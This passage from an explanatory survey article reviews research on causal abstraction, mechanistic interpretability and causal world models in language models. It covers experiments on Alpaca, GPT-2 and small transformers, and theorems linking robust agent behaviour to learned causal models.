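2. The source prompt has a range of 4.00 to 8.00 dollars and a price of 3.00. So L = 0, U = 1, and the answer is again no.
3. Moving U from the source to the base gives L = 1 and U = 1, so the high-level model predicts yes.
4. We run Alpaca on the source prompt and save the part of its activations that the alignment map assigns to U. We then run it on the base prompt with that part swapped in, and check whether it answers yes.

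The correct answer to both prompts is no, so Alpaca could not produce the predicted yes by copying the answer from the source prompt.

Wu and colleagues compared four high-level models. The table gives the best accuracy they found for each model and the approximate accuracy with randomly chosen directions.

| High-level model | Best accuracy | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower bound as a separate step | 0.90 | 0.50 |
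| Checks each bound as a separate step | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Finds the midpoint of the range, then the price's distance from it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Stores the range as one variable, then compares the price | 0.72 | 0.60 |

All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not have distinguished them. The first two do not conflict, because the first leaves open how the network checks the upper bound. The low scores of the other two are harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards. The bounds come earlier in the prompt, so Alpaca might compute a midpoint there and look it up later.

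They then tested whether the same directions worked on prompts that the search had not used. Directions found with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars were just as accurate with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. The directions for the two-variable model reached 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and also when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

These transfer tests also guard against flukes. In a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, the search found directions with an accuracy of up to 69%, about what one would get by always predicting the most common answer. The accuracy fell to zero in the transfer tests.

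### Who received the gift

The second standard task is to supply the missing name at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Linguists call the person who receives something the indirect object, hence the name indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, which rated the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. They proposed a three-step algorithm:

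1. find all the names so far (Mary, John, John);
2. remove any name that appears more than once (John);
3. output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced these steps to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. One group of heads detects that John has appeared before. A second group uses this signal to steer a third away from John, and the third group copies the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues found the heads by replacing a head's activations with those from a sentence with three unrelated names and measuring how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. A set of components like this, together with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

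When the heads that copy the name were disabled, other heads that do not normally copy it took over. An intervention can thus change which mechanism is active, which makes it harder to be sure that a circuit is complete. Parts of the circuit also serve other purposes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and identifies part of it as a general routine for copying one item from a list of options.

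### From a mechanism to new inputs

If Alpaca answers questions about dollars by checking both bounds, we would expect it to handle prices in Turkish lira the same way. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) describes a common assumption behind this expectation, that a network succeeds on new inputs if and only if it has learned a mechanism that carries out a correct algorithm for the task.

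The definition of causal abstraction does not imply that a network that matches a high-level model will succeed on new inputs, because the match is always defined over some set of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) makes this explicit by defining abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs. If the set includes the new inputs, a network that always matches a correct high-level model must answer them correctly, since swapping a variable between an input and itself is the same as running the network normally. But to establish the match we would have had to run the network on those inputs, so we would already know its answers.

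If the set leaves out the new inputs, a match on the set doesn't show whether the causal model also holds for them. Imagine a network that checks both bounds when the price is below 10 dollars and outputs "no" for any higher price. All the prices in Wu and colleagues' experiment were below 10 dollars, so this network would have passed with an accuracy of 100%. But it would wrongly output "no" for a price of 12 dollars and a range of 11 to 15 dollars.

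Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that implementing an algorithm is "not enough" to predict unobserved behaviour. They discuss a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and who then sees arrows instead of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, it should work for arrows too, but only if the child registers "up" and "down" in a form that the existing comparison step can use. Similarly, a new input to a network has to set the variables correctly, and the later layers have to use them as before. The algorithm must also be the right one for the new input.

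They give reasons to expect this in some cases. Learning tends to favour compact solutions, and a general algorithm is often more compact than a collection of special cases. They also expect prediction to work better if the alignment map picks out parts that the network relies on, which is one reason to allow only simple maps such as directions. According to a 2025 proof they discuss, nearly any network carries out nearly any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. But these reasons are hypotheses about how networks learn. The theory of causal abstraction does not itself link mechanism to generalisation, so that link needs separate evidence.

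Alpaca's directions transferred to new ranges and wordings, and Huang and colleagues found that checking for known causal variables helped predict which unfamiliar questions a model would answer correctly. But some evidence suggests that the same mechanism can also produce wrong answers. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-variable model still had an accuracy of 0.71, and its scores were high and low in much the same places in the network as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca was using its usual mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missing the right output.

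GPT-2 small provides evidence against the other half of the assumption, that success requires the proposed algorithm. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then appear twice, so step 2 of the algorithm would remove both and leave nothing to output. GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 89% of the time. When the researchers searched for the circuit behind this, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections from the added words. The three-step algorithm no longer described what these heads did on the new sentences.

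Testing the original circuit on its own would have been misleading, because it did better than the full network. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. Here, that cut the connections that would have signalled that Mary also appears twice, so the isolated circuit suppressed only John's name. Its score for Mary exceeded its score for John by 2.72 on average, compared with 2.12 in the full network. When Mary's name appeared three times, the gap was 3.17 in the isolated circuit and 1.23 in the full network.

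### Descriptions that fit only some inputs

An accuracy of 70% could mean that a high-level model describes the network correctly on most inputs, or poorly on all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, faced this ambiguity with a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth layer, they could find each number separately. By the eleventh, only the total remained. In the layers between, every high-level model with an intermediate step fitted only partly. A model that went straight from the three numbers to the total fitted perfectly at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the network adds them.

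Their solution is to combine several high-level models and assign each input to one of them. For example, the network might add x and y first for some inputs, and y and z first for others. Inputs that none of these models fits are assigned to the empty model, which has no intermediate steps. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the empty model, and look for the strongest combination that reaches a chosen accuracy.

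On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, single models covered at most 50% of the inputs when the required accuracy was 100%, and a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although each of its components covered less than half. When the required accuracy was only 80%, the single models covered all the inputs, so the benefit of combining models depends on the threshold. The method also assigns inputs to models based on the results of interventions on those inputs, so it gives no rule for assigning untested inputs.

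Li, Tan and colleagues (May 2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. Their method has four steps:

1. keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly;
2. find a candidate alignment map, for example by distributed alignment search;
3. look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs match when the variable moves in either direction;
4. train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

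Li and colleagues first applied the method to a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". At one early location, the variable for the final answer had an accuracy of 0.78. The method found a large group in which "A and B" was false, so the answer was simply C. This suggested that the location held only C. The accuracy supports this, because a location that held only C would score 0.81 if A, B and C were independent and each true half the time. By repeating the procedure, they recovered "A and B" as a separate step. This ruled out the possibility that the network was computing "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always has the same answer.

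A second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google. The prompt listed ten people and what each had poured into what, and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the network finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs matched this hypothesis. Sorting the inputs showed that it held for the first three positions and the last one, but failed for the six in between. The network's answers were more than 98% correct overall, so it must have had another way of finding the answers at those six positions. A classifier based on the network's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis's accuracy was 98%. These inputs came from the same kind of list, so it is unclear how well the sorting would work on other kinds of input.

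In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the subspace in which Llama 3.1 8B represents the language of a city. Swaps between cities gave the predicted answer 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. This is weaker support than the Gemma result, because when two cities share a language the predicted answer stays the same, and a swap that did nothing would pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages could have shown that the subspace represents language, and most of these failed.

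## The view that language models learn the causes behind their training text

Suppose the storm town's archive recorded ten consequences of the weather instead of two, such as closed schools and fallen trees. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a table of how often each one occurs needs 1,023 numbers (the frequencies add up to one, which gives the last). But if the consequences depend on one another only through the storm, 21 numbers are enough: the probability of a storm, and the probability of each consequence with and without one. A network with limited capacity might therefore come to represent the storm by learning to predict the archive, even though none of its texts record the weather.

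This is a reason to expect language models to learn the causes behind their text, but it is not proof that they do. Training might not find the shorter description, or might find a short one that is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested the idea in artificial worlds, where they know the causes because they wrote them.

### Outcomes that the text settles and outcomes it leaves open

In the robot world that Jin and Rinard studied, the training text never shows the grids between the first and the last, so these grids are latent variables. A network that represents them might only be reflecting what the text implies, or it might have gone beyond that. Jin and Rinard precisely define the difference.

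An outcome is the value of a latent variable in one particular case, such as the robot's position after the third instruction of a given program. For a class of causal models that share the same variables, an outcome is bound if every model that could have produced the training text gives it the same value. It is free if at least two of those models give it different values.

The final grids in the training text show where robots stand after six to ten instructions. Jin and Rinard assume that a million texts cover enough cases to determine all of these outcomes, so they count these outcomes as bound. The outcomes after one to five instructions are free, as are those after 11 to 15, which appear only in their longer test programs.

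The early grids are free because the class includes causal models in which "move" has a different effect at different steps. Without these models, the text would determine the early grids too, because comparing a six-instruction program with the same program plus one instruction shows what the added instruction does, and the same rule would apply at earlier steps. Whether an outcome is free therefore depends on which causal models we consider. A network that represents the free grids correctly is consistent with an assumption that the text does not require, which is that instructions keep the same meaning at every step.

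### Subtracting what the probe learns

Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million weights that wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of starting and final grids. They trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock from the network's activations after each instruction. For this test, they replaced the final grid in the prompt with a second copy of the starting grid, so that the prompt did not contain the result.

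A probe can score well without the network having worked out anything. The activations contain the instructions, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to carry them out itself. To correct for this, Jin and Rinard imagined a second world in which "turn right", "turn left" and "move" exchange their meanings. Let A(M, M′) be a probe's accuracy when the network learned from world M and the probe has to report the grids of world M′. The network's contribution is

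A(M, M) − A(M′, M)

which is the accuracy that would be lost if the network had learned from the other world. Measuring it directly would mean training a second network. Jin and Rinard instead kept the same network and trained a second probe, which gives

A(M, M) − A(M, M′).

If A(M, M′) is at least as large as A(M′, M), this less demanding measurement cannot overestimate the network's contribution. In the robot world, the two values should be equal because the worlds differ only in which word goes with which action.

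The table shows the results for probes with one and two hidden layers, each trained and tested on the same kind of outcome.

| Outcomes | Raw accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | 48%, 51% | 12%, 15% |
| Free | 52%, 58% | 4%, 7% |

The network appears to represent the free grids better than the bound ones in the raw figures, but worse in the corrected figures. On the free grids, the larger probe was correct about 51% of the time even when it had to report a world that the network had never learned from. Some of these grids may be easy for any probe, since a robot that has followed one or two instructions is still close to where it started.

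The corrected figures were positive for all three probe sizes that Jin and Rinard tried, and also when they trained a probe on bound grids and tested it on free ones. The latter result is the most relevant to generalisation because it suggests that the network encodes both kinds of grid in partly the same way.

The size of the correction depends on the choice of the second world. Jin and Rinard warn that if it is poorly chosen, the result would also include the difference between the two worlds. For example, if the second world's grids were harder to read, the effect of that difference would be wrongly attributed to the network.

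A corrected figure of 4% means that the true grids were somewhat easier to read from the network's activations than the grids of a world where the instructions' meanings were exchanged. It doesn't mean that the network represents 4% of the grids. The result is evidence that the network learned something about what the instructions do, but that could be a rough sense of direction or a nearly complete map that the probes read badly. The result also doesn't show that the network uses this information when it writes programs.

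### Inferring a hidden common cause

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) combined a test of this kind with interventions on the activations. Their artificial world resembles three storm towns, each with its own vocabulary. In each town, a cause is positive or negative with equal probability, and two effects each copy it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the town. Each training text lists the values of the cause and both effects in random order, so position does not reveal which is the cause.

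In one town, they left out of training every prediction of the cause from both effects. The networks could learn to make this inference only in the other two towns. By Bayes's rule, the log-odds that the cause is positive should be

- λ = log(p / (1 − p)) after one positive effect,
- 2λ after two positive effects,
- 0 if the effects disagree,

where p is the probability that an effect copies its cause. With p = 0.9, one positive effect makes a positive cause 90% likely and two make it nearly 99% likely.

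Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny networks with 4,051 weights each. In the town with the missing cases, the networks favoured the right answer after seeing both effects but were underconfident, with log-odds below 2λ. Their error on these cases was roughly ten times their overall error, but far smaller than a random baseline's.

They also traced how the networks did this. An early step averages the activations for the two effects. The result is a direction that represents "positive" or "negative", unless the effects disagree and cancel out. The average is no stronger for two agreeing effects than for one. But the activations as a whole become smaller when both effects are present, so a later step that rescales them to a standard size amplifies the direction. In the town with the missing cases, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains the underconfidence.

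Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along this direction. If q is the network's probability that the cause is positive, its probability for the effect it has not yet seen should be pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The two predictions changed together approximately as this formula requires. So the networks used the information, which the probes in the robot world could not establish.

However, the networks could not have learned the direction of causation, because the archive would contain the same frequencies if headlines caused storms and storms then cancelled flights. The networks represented a variable that links headlines and cancellations, but only the researchers knew that it caused both.

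### Learning from records of interventions

Records of interventions can distinguish between causal models that fit the same observations. Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that passively collected text can describe interventions. They give the example of Alice in Wonderland, who eats a cake to find out whether it will make her larger or smaller.

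Researchers generated text from 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables. Each variable was a sum of earlier variables, each multiplied by −1, 0 or 1, plus a constant and noise. Some texts recorded the variables' values after up to two interventions. Others contained a counterfactual question and its answer. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training data included only the records of values, with no counterfactual questions.

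The network nevertheless answered counterfactual questions about these 1,000 models with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. Its error was 0.017 for the models whose questions had appeared in training. It could not have memorised the answers for the 1,000 models, so it must have combined what it learned about each one from the records with a general method learned from questions about the other models.

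Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained linear probes to predict the multipliers and constants from the network's activations. The probes predicted the first variable's constant almost perfectly, and the other nine quantities with peak accuracies of 50% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. They then altered the activations until the probe indicated that the first variable affected the second, an effect absent from the original causal model. In the case they show, the network's answers changed to match the altered causal model.

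This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a causal model that a network uses. But the task was easier than discovering causes usually is. The arrows always ran from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, and there were no hidden confounders. Given those two facts, even records without interventions would have been enough to work out the multipliers. The network could also learn how to answer counterfactual questions from tens of thousands of other causal models.

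Hidden confounders make causes harder to learn. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small networks to predict how setting a variable X affects another variable Y, with four records about the system in the prompt. In the 50 test systems, raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes Y tend to be low when X is high. A network that received only observational records predicted the wrong direction in 29 systems and the right one in 7, which is expected because such records do not identify the effect. A network that received only records of interventions on X was right in 41 systems and wrong in 4.

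The most informative case is a network that received two observational records and two records of interventions. Although it had relevant evidence from interventions, it was right in 18 systems and wrong in 19. When Xun removed the observational records from its prompts, the network was right in 7 of the 9 systems tested. It had learned to use interventions, but it often followed the correlation when the prompt contained both kinds of record.

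### Counterfactuals from examples in the prompt

In Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, the network stored the causal models in its weights. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) studies whether a network can infer a causal model from examples in its prompt. Each example is a pair of numbers x and y, where y = βx + u. The slope β is the same throughout a prompt, and the noise u differs between examples. The network then has to predict what y would have been in one of the examples if x had been different.

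If the slope is 2 and the chosen example has x = 3 and y = 7, the noise is 1. With x = 5 and the same noise, y would have been 11. The network therefore has to estimate the slope from all the examples but take the noise from only the chosen one.

A network with the GPT-2 design came close to the lowest possible error once the prompt contained enough examples. When Miller and colleagues removed its attention heads, which carry information between positions, its error stayed as high as that of always guessing the average. Networks with only attention heads could still learn the task. Spreading eight heads over eight layers worked better than putting all eight in one, which fits a calculation with several steps.

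Greater variety in the training problems also reduced the error, including on test problems drawn from a different distribution. But the networks were trained directly on counterfactual answers, so this experiment does not show that they would learn the procedure from ordinary prediction. Miller and colleagues also restrict their theory to cases where x, y and the rule together determine the noise. In the storm town example, the rule that flips a report meets this condition, but the two coins do not.

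### What the order of the words adds

A later token cannot cause an earlier one, so the order of a text rules out one possible explanation for a correlation between two tokens. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier tokens if the text satisfies standard causal assumptions.

These algorithms rely on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. In the storm town, headlines and flight reports are conditionally independent given the weather. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences and found that the networks learned the required independences by ranking the probabilities correctly rather than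 by matching their exact values. In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart use the same idea to extract a causal graph from a single sequence of events, such as a vehicle's diagnostic log.

Standard causal assumptions usually exclude hidden common causes, which are what make the storm town difficult. If the newspaper always prints the headline before the flight report and never mentions the weather, an algorithm that relies on these assumptions will draw an arrow from the headline to the report. That arrow is wrong for the town, though it could be right for a causal model of the text's tokens.

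Apparent discoveries of causal structure can also disappear under closer testing. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, examined a network trained to predict the next step of several time series. A simple calculation on its weights seemed to reveal which series helped predict which others, and records of interventions seemed to improve the result. Only a much narrower result remained after further tests, which included comparisons with networks of the same size.

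### Words that make a difference

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that Pearl's framework is a poor guide to how language models learn causes, because networks don't carry out its calculations during training. He instead proposes the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous in the nineteenth century. For example, to find out which switch controls a light, we flip one switch at a time. A switch makes a difference if flipping it changes the light, and is irrelevant otherwise.

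Pietsch applies this to words. Suppose a training text says that the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". In similar sentences, replacing "German" with "French" changes "Hund" to "chien", and replacing "dog" with "cat" changes "Hund" to "Katze". Replacing "word" with "token" leaves "Hund" in place. A network that ignores one of the first two changes, or responds to the third, will predict at least one of these sentences badly. Training therefore pushes the network to rely on the words that make a difference to the last word.

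This works only if the text contains the right comparisons. If the only other sentence said that the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat", three words would have changed at once, and the text would not show which one mattered. Pietsch expects a network with limited capacity to learn a simple answer in such cases, though it may be wrong.

He also argues that the method protects networks from misleading correlations. Rain makes streets wet, and people in raincoats are a sign of wet streets 95% of the time. A network that predicts wet streets from rain will make fewer errors than one that also relies on raincoats, so training should teach networks to ignore raincoats.

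But this requires the text to mention the rain. If it mentions only raincoats, the best prediction uses those. Pietsch recognises the general condition, which is that nothing outside the given words should affect the next word unless those words already reflect it. He thinks the success of language models shows that this condition roughly holds. The storm town example suggests otherwise, since the headline makes a difference to the text but not to the flights. A network that predicts the text perfectly has learned only that the headline makes a difference to the text, and its success is no evidence about whether the headline makes a difference to the flights.

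This account may not predict anything that Pearl's framework rules out. Pietsch notes that language models benefit from varied text and from having duplicates removed, and that they invent facts on topics where they had too little data. Pearl's framework is compatible with all of this, because it describes causal models and what evidence can establish about them, not how a network learns. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network could have learned by something like the method of difference and still have formed a structural causal model that the researchers could read and edit.

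A more distinctive prediction would be that a network's reliance on a word depends more on whether the training text contains pairs of sentences that isolate the word's effect than on how often the word appears. Researchers could test this by adding or removing such pairs and retraining the network. Pietsch's argument is philosophical and includes no such experiment.

The philosopher Serena Galli has objected to Pietsch's account of induction, arguing that several causal explanations can fit the same differences and that a difference does not reveal which of two things is the cause. Pietsch replies in *Big Data and Causation* (2026) that his account can deal with both problems if one accepts assumptions he calls "admittedly controversial".

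### When nobody knows what produced the text

Nobody can write down the causal model that produced the text on the web. This makes Jin and Rinard's correction very difficult, because it requires knowing what the text would have been if the world had worked differently. For some variables, that question hardly makes sense. Jin and Rinard ask, for example, what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. Without the correction, researchers have only the raw accuracy. In one case in the robot world, the raw accuracy was 58% and the corrected figure was 7%.

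The distinction between bound and free outcomes also becomes harder to apply, because applying it requires an agreed class of causal models as well as the complete training text. Outsiders have neither for most large language models.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that web text describes many interventions. In their artificial text, however, a special symbol marked every intervention, and the program recorded the results whatever they were. People write about only some results. A newspaper is more likely to report a cancelled flight than one that left on time, so what happens affects what gets into the text.

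The variable that best predicts a text may also be something about its author. If the storm town's editor mistakes a calm day for a stormy one, everything in that day's paper may reflect the mistake. A network trained on the paper would then predict it better by representing the editor's belief than the actual weather. The belief and the weather agree on nine days out of ten, and a probe trained and tested only on those days could not show which one the network represents.

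## Theorems linking reliable behaviour in new conditions to a causal world model

The correlations in the storm town's archive would mislead a network if someone bribed the editor or the climate turned mild. A network that predicted well through all such changes would seem to need some knowledge of what causes what. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to pursue an objective. If an agent does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, so the result would cover any language model that met its conditions.

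### What the theorem assumes

The agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. Its regret is the gap between its average utility and the highest average achievable from the same observations. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture of local interventions picks one of them at random with set probabilities.

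The theorem has three main conditions.

- The decision does not influence anything in the environment that goes on to affect the utility. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, and driving a car does not.
- No single way of deciding is best in every possible environment.
- The agent keeps its regret below some bound δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe. It knows which mixture is in force but has had no practice under it.

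An observer who knows the variables and the utility function can then use the agent's decisions alone to work out a causal model of everything that influences the utility. If δ is zero, the model is exact. If δ is small, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

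### Reading the causes off an agent's choices

A traveller in the storm town can illustrate how the proof works. Each morning she decides whether to go to the airport. Going is worth 1 if her flight leaves and 0 if it doesn't, and staying home is worth 0.5 either way. We treat the reports as accurate, so C = 1 means a cancelled flight. The traveller always makes the best choice. An observer knows the variables and the traveller's utilities, but not what causes what, and wants to find out how often flights are cancelled when someone forces the paper to run the headline.

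1. The observer tells her that the editor must run the headline, do(H=1). She goes to the airport.
2. The observer tells her that the airport has cancelled everything, do(C=1). She stays at home.
3. The observer tells her that a lottery will choose between the two, with probability q for the headline and 1 − q for the cancellation. As q rises from 0 to 1, she switches from staying to going at about q = 0.76.

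At the switch, where q is 0.76, both choices must be equally good. If x is the probability that her flight leaves when the paper has to run the headline, going is worth qx, so 0.76x = 0.5 and x is 0.66. This means 34% of flights are cancelled under that intervention. The same procedure with do(H=0) also gives 34%, so the headline has no effect on flights. With do(W=1) and do(W=0), it gives 90% and 10%, so the weather does affect them. She must not see the paper during these tests, because the headline could reveal the result of the lottery. The theorem counts hiding an observation as a local intervention.

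The general proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards to their causes. An observer can infer less precise probabilities from an imperfect agent. If the traveller's regret can be as high as 0.05, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.83, and the observer can conclude only that the forced headline leads to cancellations between 27% and 40% of the time. That is precise enough to show that the weather matters, but the observer could miss a small effect of the headline.

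Richens and Everitt tested this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the procedure can work on agents that generalise imperfectly. But they calculated the agent's choices from the true causal model, so the test gives no evidence about whether training produces such agents.

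The theorem implies that some kinds of training cannot produce an agent that chooses well under every intervention. Records of headlines and flights fit several causal explanations, so without further assumptions no algorithm could produce such a traveller from those records alone. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new conditions as containing a hidden causal discovery problem.

### New goals in a familiar environment

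In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a multi-step goal and acts until it succeeds or fails. They show that an agent competent at enough such goals in the same environment must have learned how likely each action is to move the environment from any given state to any other.

The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that opens with an unknown probability P on each push. The robot can achieve its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. The robot's choice of button shows which outcome is more likely. If P is 0.3, a perfect robot presses blue for k = 14 and red for k = 15, so we can infer that P is close to 15/50.

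Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ now be its failure rate, defined so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals it falls to about 0.02. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success must encode an accurate model if it maintains that ratio on long enough goals.

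This result does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, but it would choose that action whether it worked 90% of the time or 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on the probability of any single transition.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The model they recovered from these agents was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

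Success at new goals requires less causal knowledge than success in new environments. An agent might know, for each of its actions, the probability of every combination of storms and cancelled flights tomorrow. It could then plan for any goal in an unchanged town without knowing whether storms cause cancellations or cancellations cause storms. If the airport announced that it would stay open in all weather, the agent would need to know whether staying open would prevent storms. Skill at many tasks in a familiar environment is therefore weaker evidence of a causal world model than success after the environment has changed.

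### What familiar behaviour reveals about unfamiliar behaviour

Both theorems assume an agent that succeeds in a wide range of conditions. Someone deciding whether to release a system, however, usually has records of its behaviour in familiar conditions and wants to know what it will do in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much can be inferred from such records if the agent acts on an internal causal model.

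The theorems assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each of its decisions in the familiar environment. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The evaluator doesn't know the model, and many models may fit the records.

Let Y be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and consider an intervention that sets a variable Z to the value z. For a given decision, let m be the average of Y in the records where Z = z, and let p be the share of records where Z = z. If the agent observes nothing else before deciding, its own estimate of Y under do(Z = z) must lie between

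pm and pm + (1 − p).

This is because the intervention changes nothing when Z would have been z anyway, and Y averages m in those cases. The records do not show what would happen in the remaining cases, so Y's average there could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in the agent's model.

If Y averages 0.8 when Z = z and z occurs 90% of the time, the lower limit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the upper limit is 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. If z occurs only 10% of the time, the limits are 0.08 and 0.98. The agent may have behaved equally well in both cases, but in the second the evaluator has learned almost nothing about what the agent expects after the intervention.

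The evaluator can rule out a decision only if its upper limit is below another decision's lower limit. Suppose a rival decision has an average Y of 0.5 when Z = z. If z occurs 90% of the time, the rival's limits are 0.45 and 0.55, so an agent that can get at least 0.72 will not choose it. If z occurs 10% of the time, the rival's limits are 0.05 and 0.95, and the evaluator can't rule out either decision. If the decision does not affect the probability p of z, the evaluator can rule one out only when the two averages for Z = z differ by more than (1 − p)/p. These averages can differ by at most 1, so prediction is impossible in this setting unless z occurs more than half the time.

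Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Among the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time. Hospitals then want to use the AI for patients after another drug has fixed their blood pressure at that level. In one causal model that fits all the records, the first treatment would work for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. In another that also fits them, the first would work for 40% and the second for 80%. AIs with these two models would have behaved identically until then, but would now recommend different treatments.

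Records from several environments can narrow the limits, and so can knowing that certain variables have no hidden common cause. The limits widen if the agent's model is slightly wrong about the familiar environment, or if the agent pursues a goal that only correlates with the one the evaluator measures. If the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not how, the evaluator can't rule out any decision.

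These limits are consistent with the 2024 theorem. If we knew that an agent had low regret under every intervention, we could predict that it would choose well under a new one. Good behaviour in one environment does not show that the agent has low regret under every intervention.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Next-token prediction qualifies as a decision task in these theorems, where an agent needs only decisions and a score, not desires. During pretraining, when a language model learns to predict ordinary text, it makes a prediction at every token, and its training loss gives the score. Its regret is its loss minus the lowest possible loss. The prediction doesn't alter the text it is scored on, and Richens and Everitt count generative tasks as meeting their condition on decisions as long as the outputs stay out of the training data.

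The condition about interventions is much harder to meet. A network that predicts the archive perfectly has no regret there, but the archive is only one environment. Web text comes from many places and periods, which gives a network more variety to learn from. But training lowers the average loss, which can stay low even if the network does badly under rare conditions. Many possible interventions have never happened, and hidden confounders affect much of what people have recorded.

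*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an agent robustly capable if its decisions are optimal under every shift. Low pretraining loss does not show that a language model is close to robustly capable. Researchers could measure how close it is on a particular topic by describing interventions in the prompt, such as a bribed editor or a new landing system, and scoring the model's predictions. If the model predicted well under many interventions, the theorem would give some reason to think it had learned the causes involved. It is unclear how strong that reason would be, because the theorem requires low regret under every mixture, and the 90% result comes from environments with only two hidden variables.

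The 2025 theorem does not apply to pretraining, because each prediction is scored only on the next token, so the model is not trained to pursue longer-term goals. A language model's outputs are already probabilities for how the text will continue, so no theorem is needed to show that it models text. These probabilities alone don't show whether the model has also learned about the weather that the text describes.

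When developers train a pretrained language model further by rewarding it for completing a task such as repairing a program, the model works toward a goal over several steps, and its actions affect what it sees next. This violates the 2024 theorem's condition that decisions don't affect the environment. But in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

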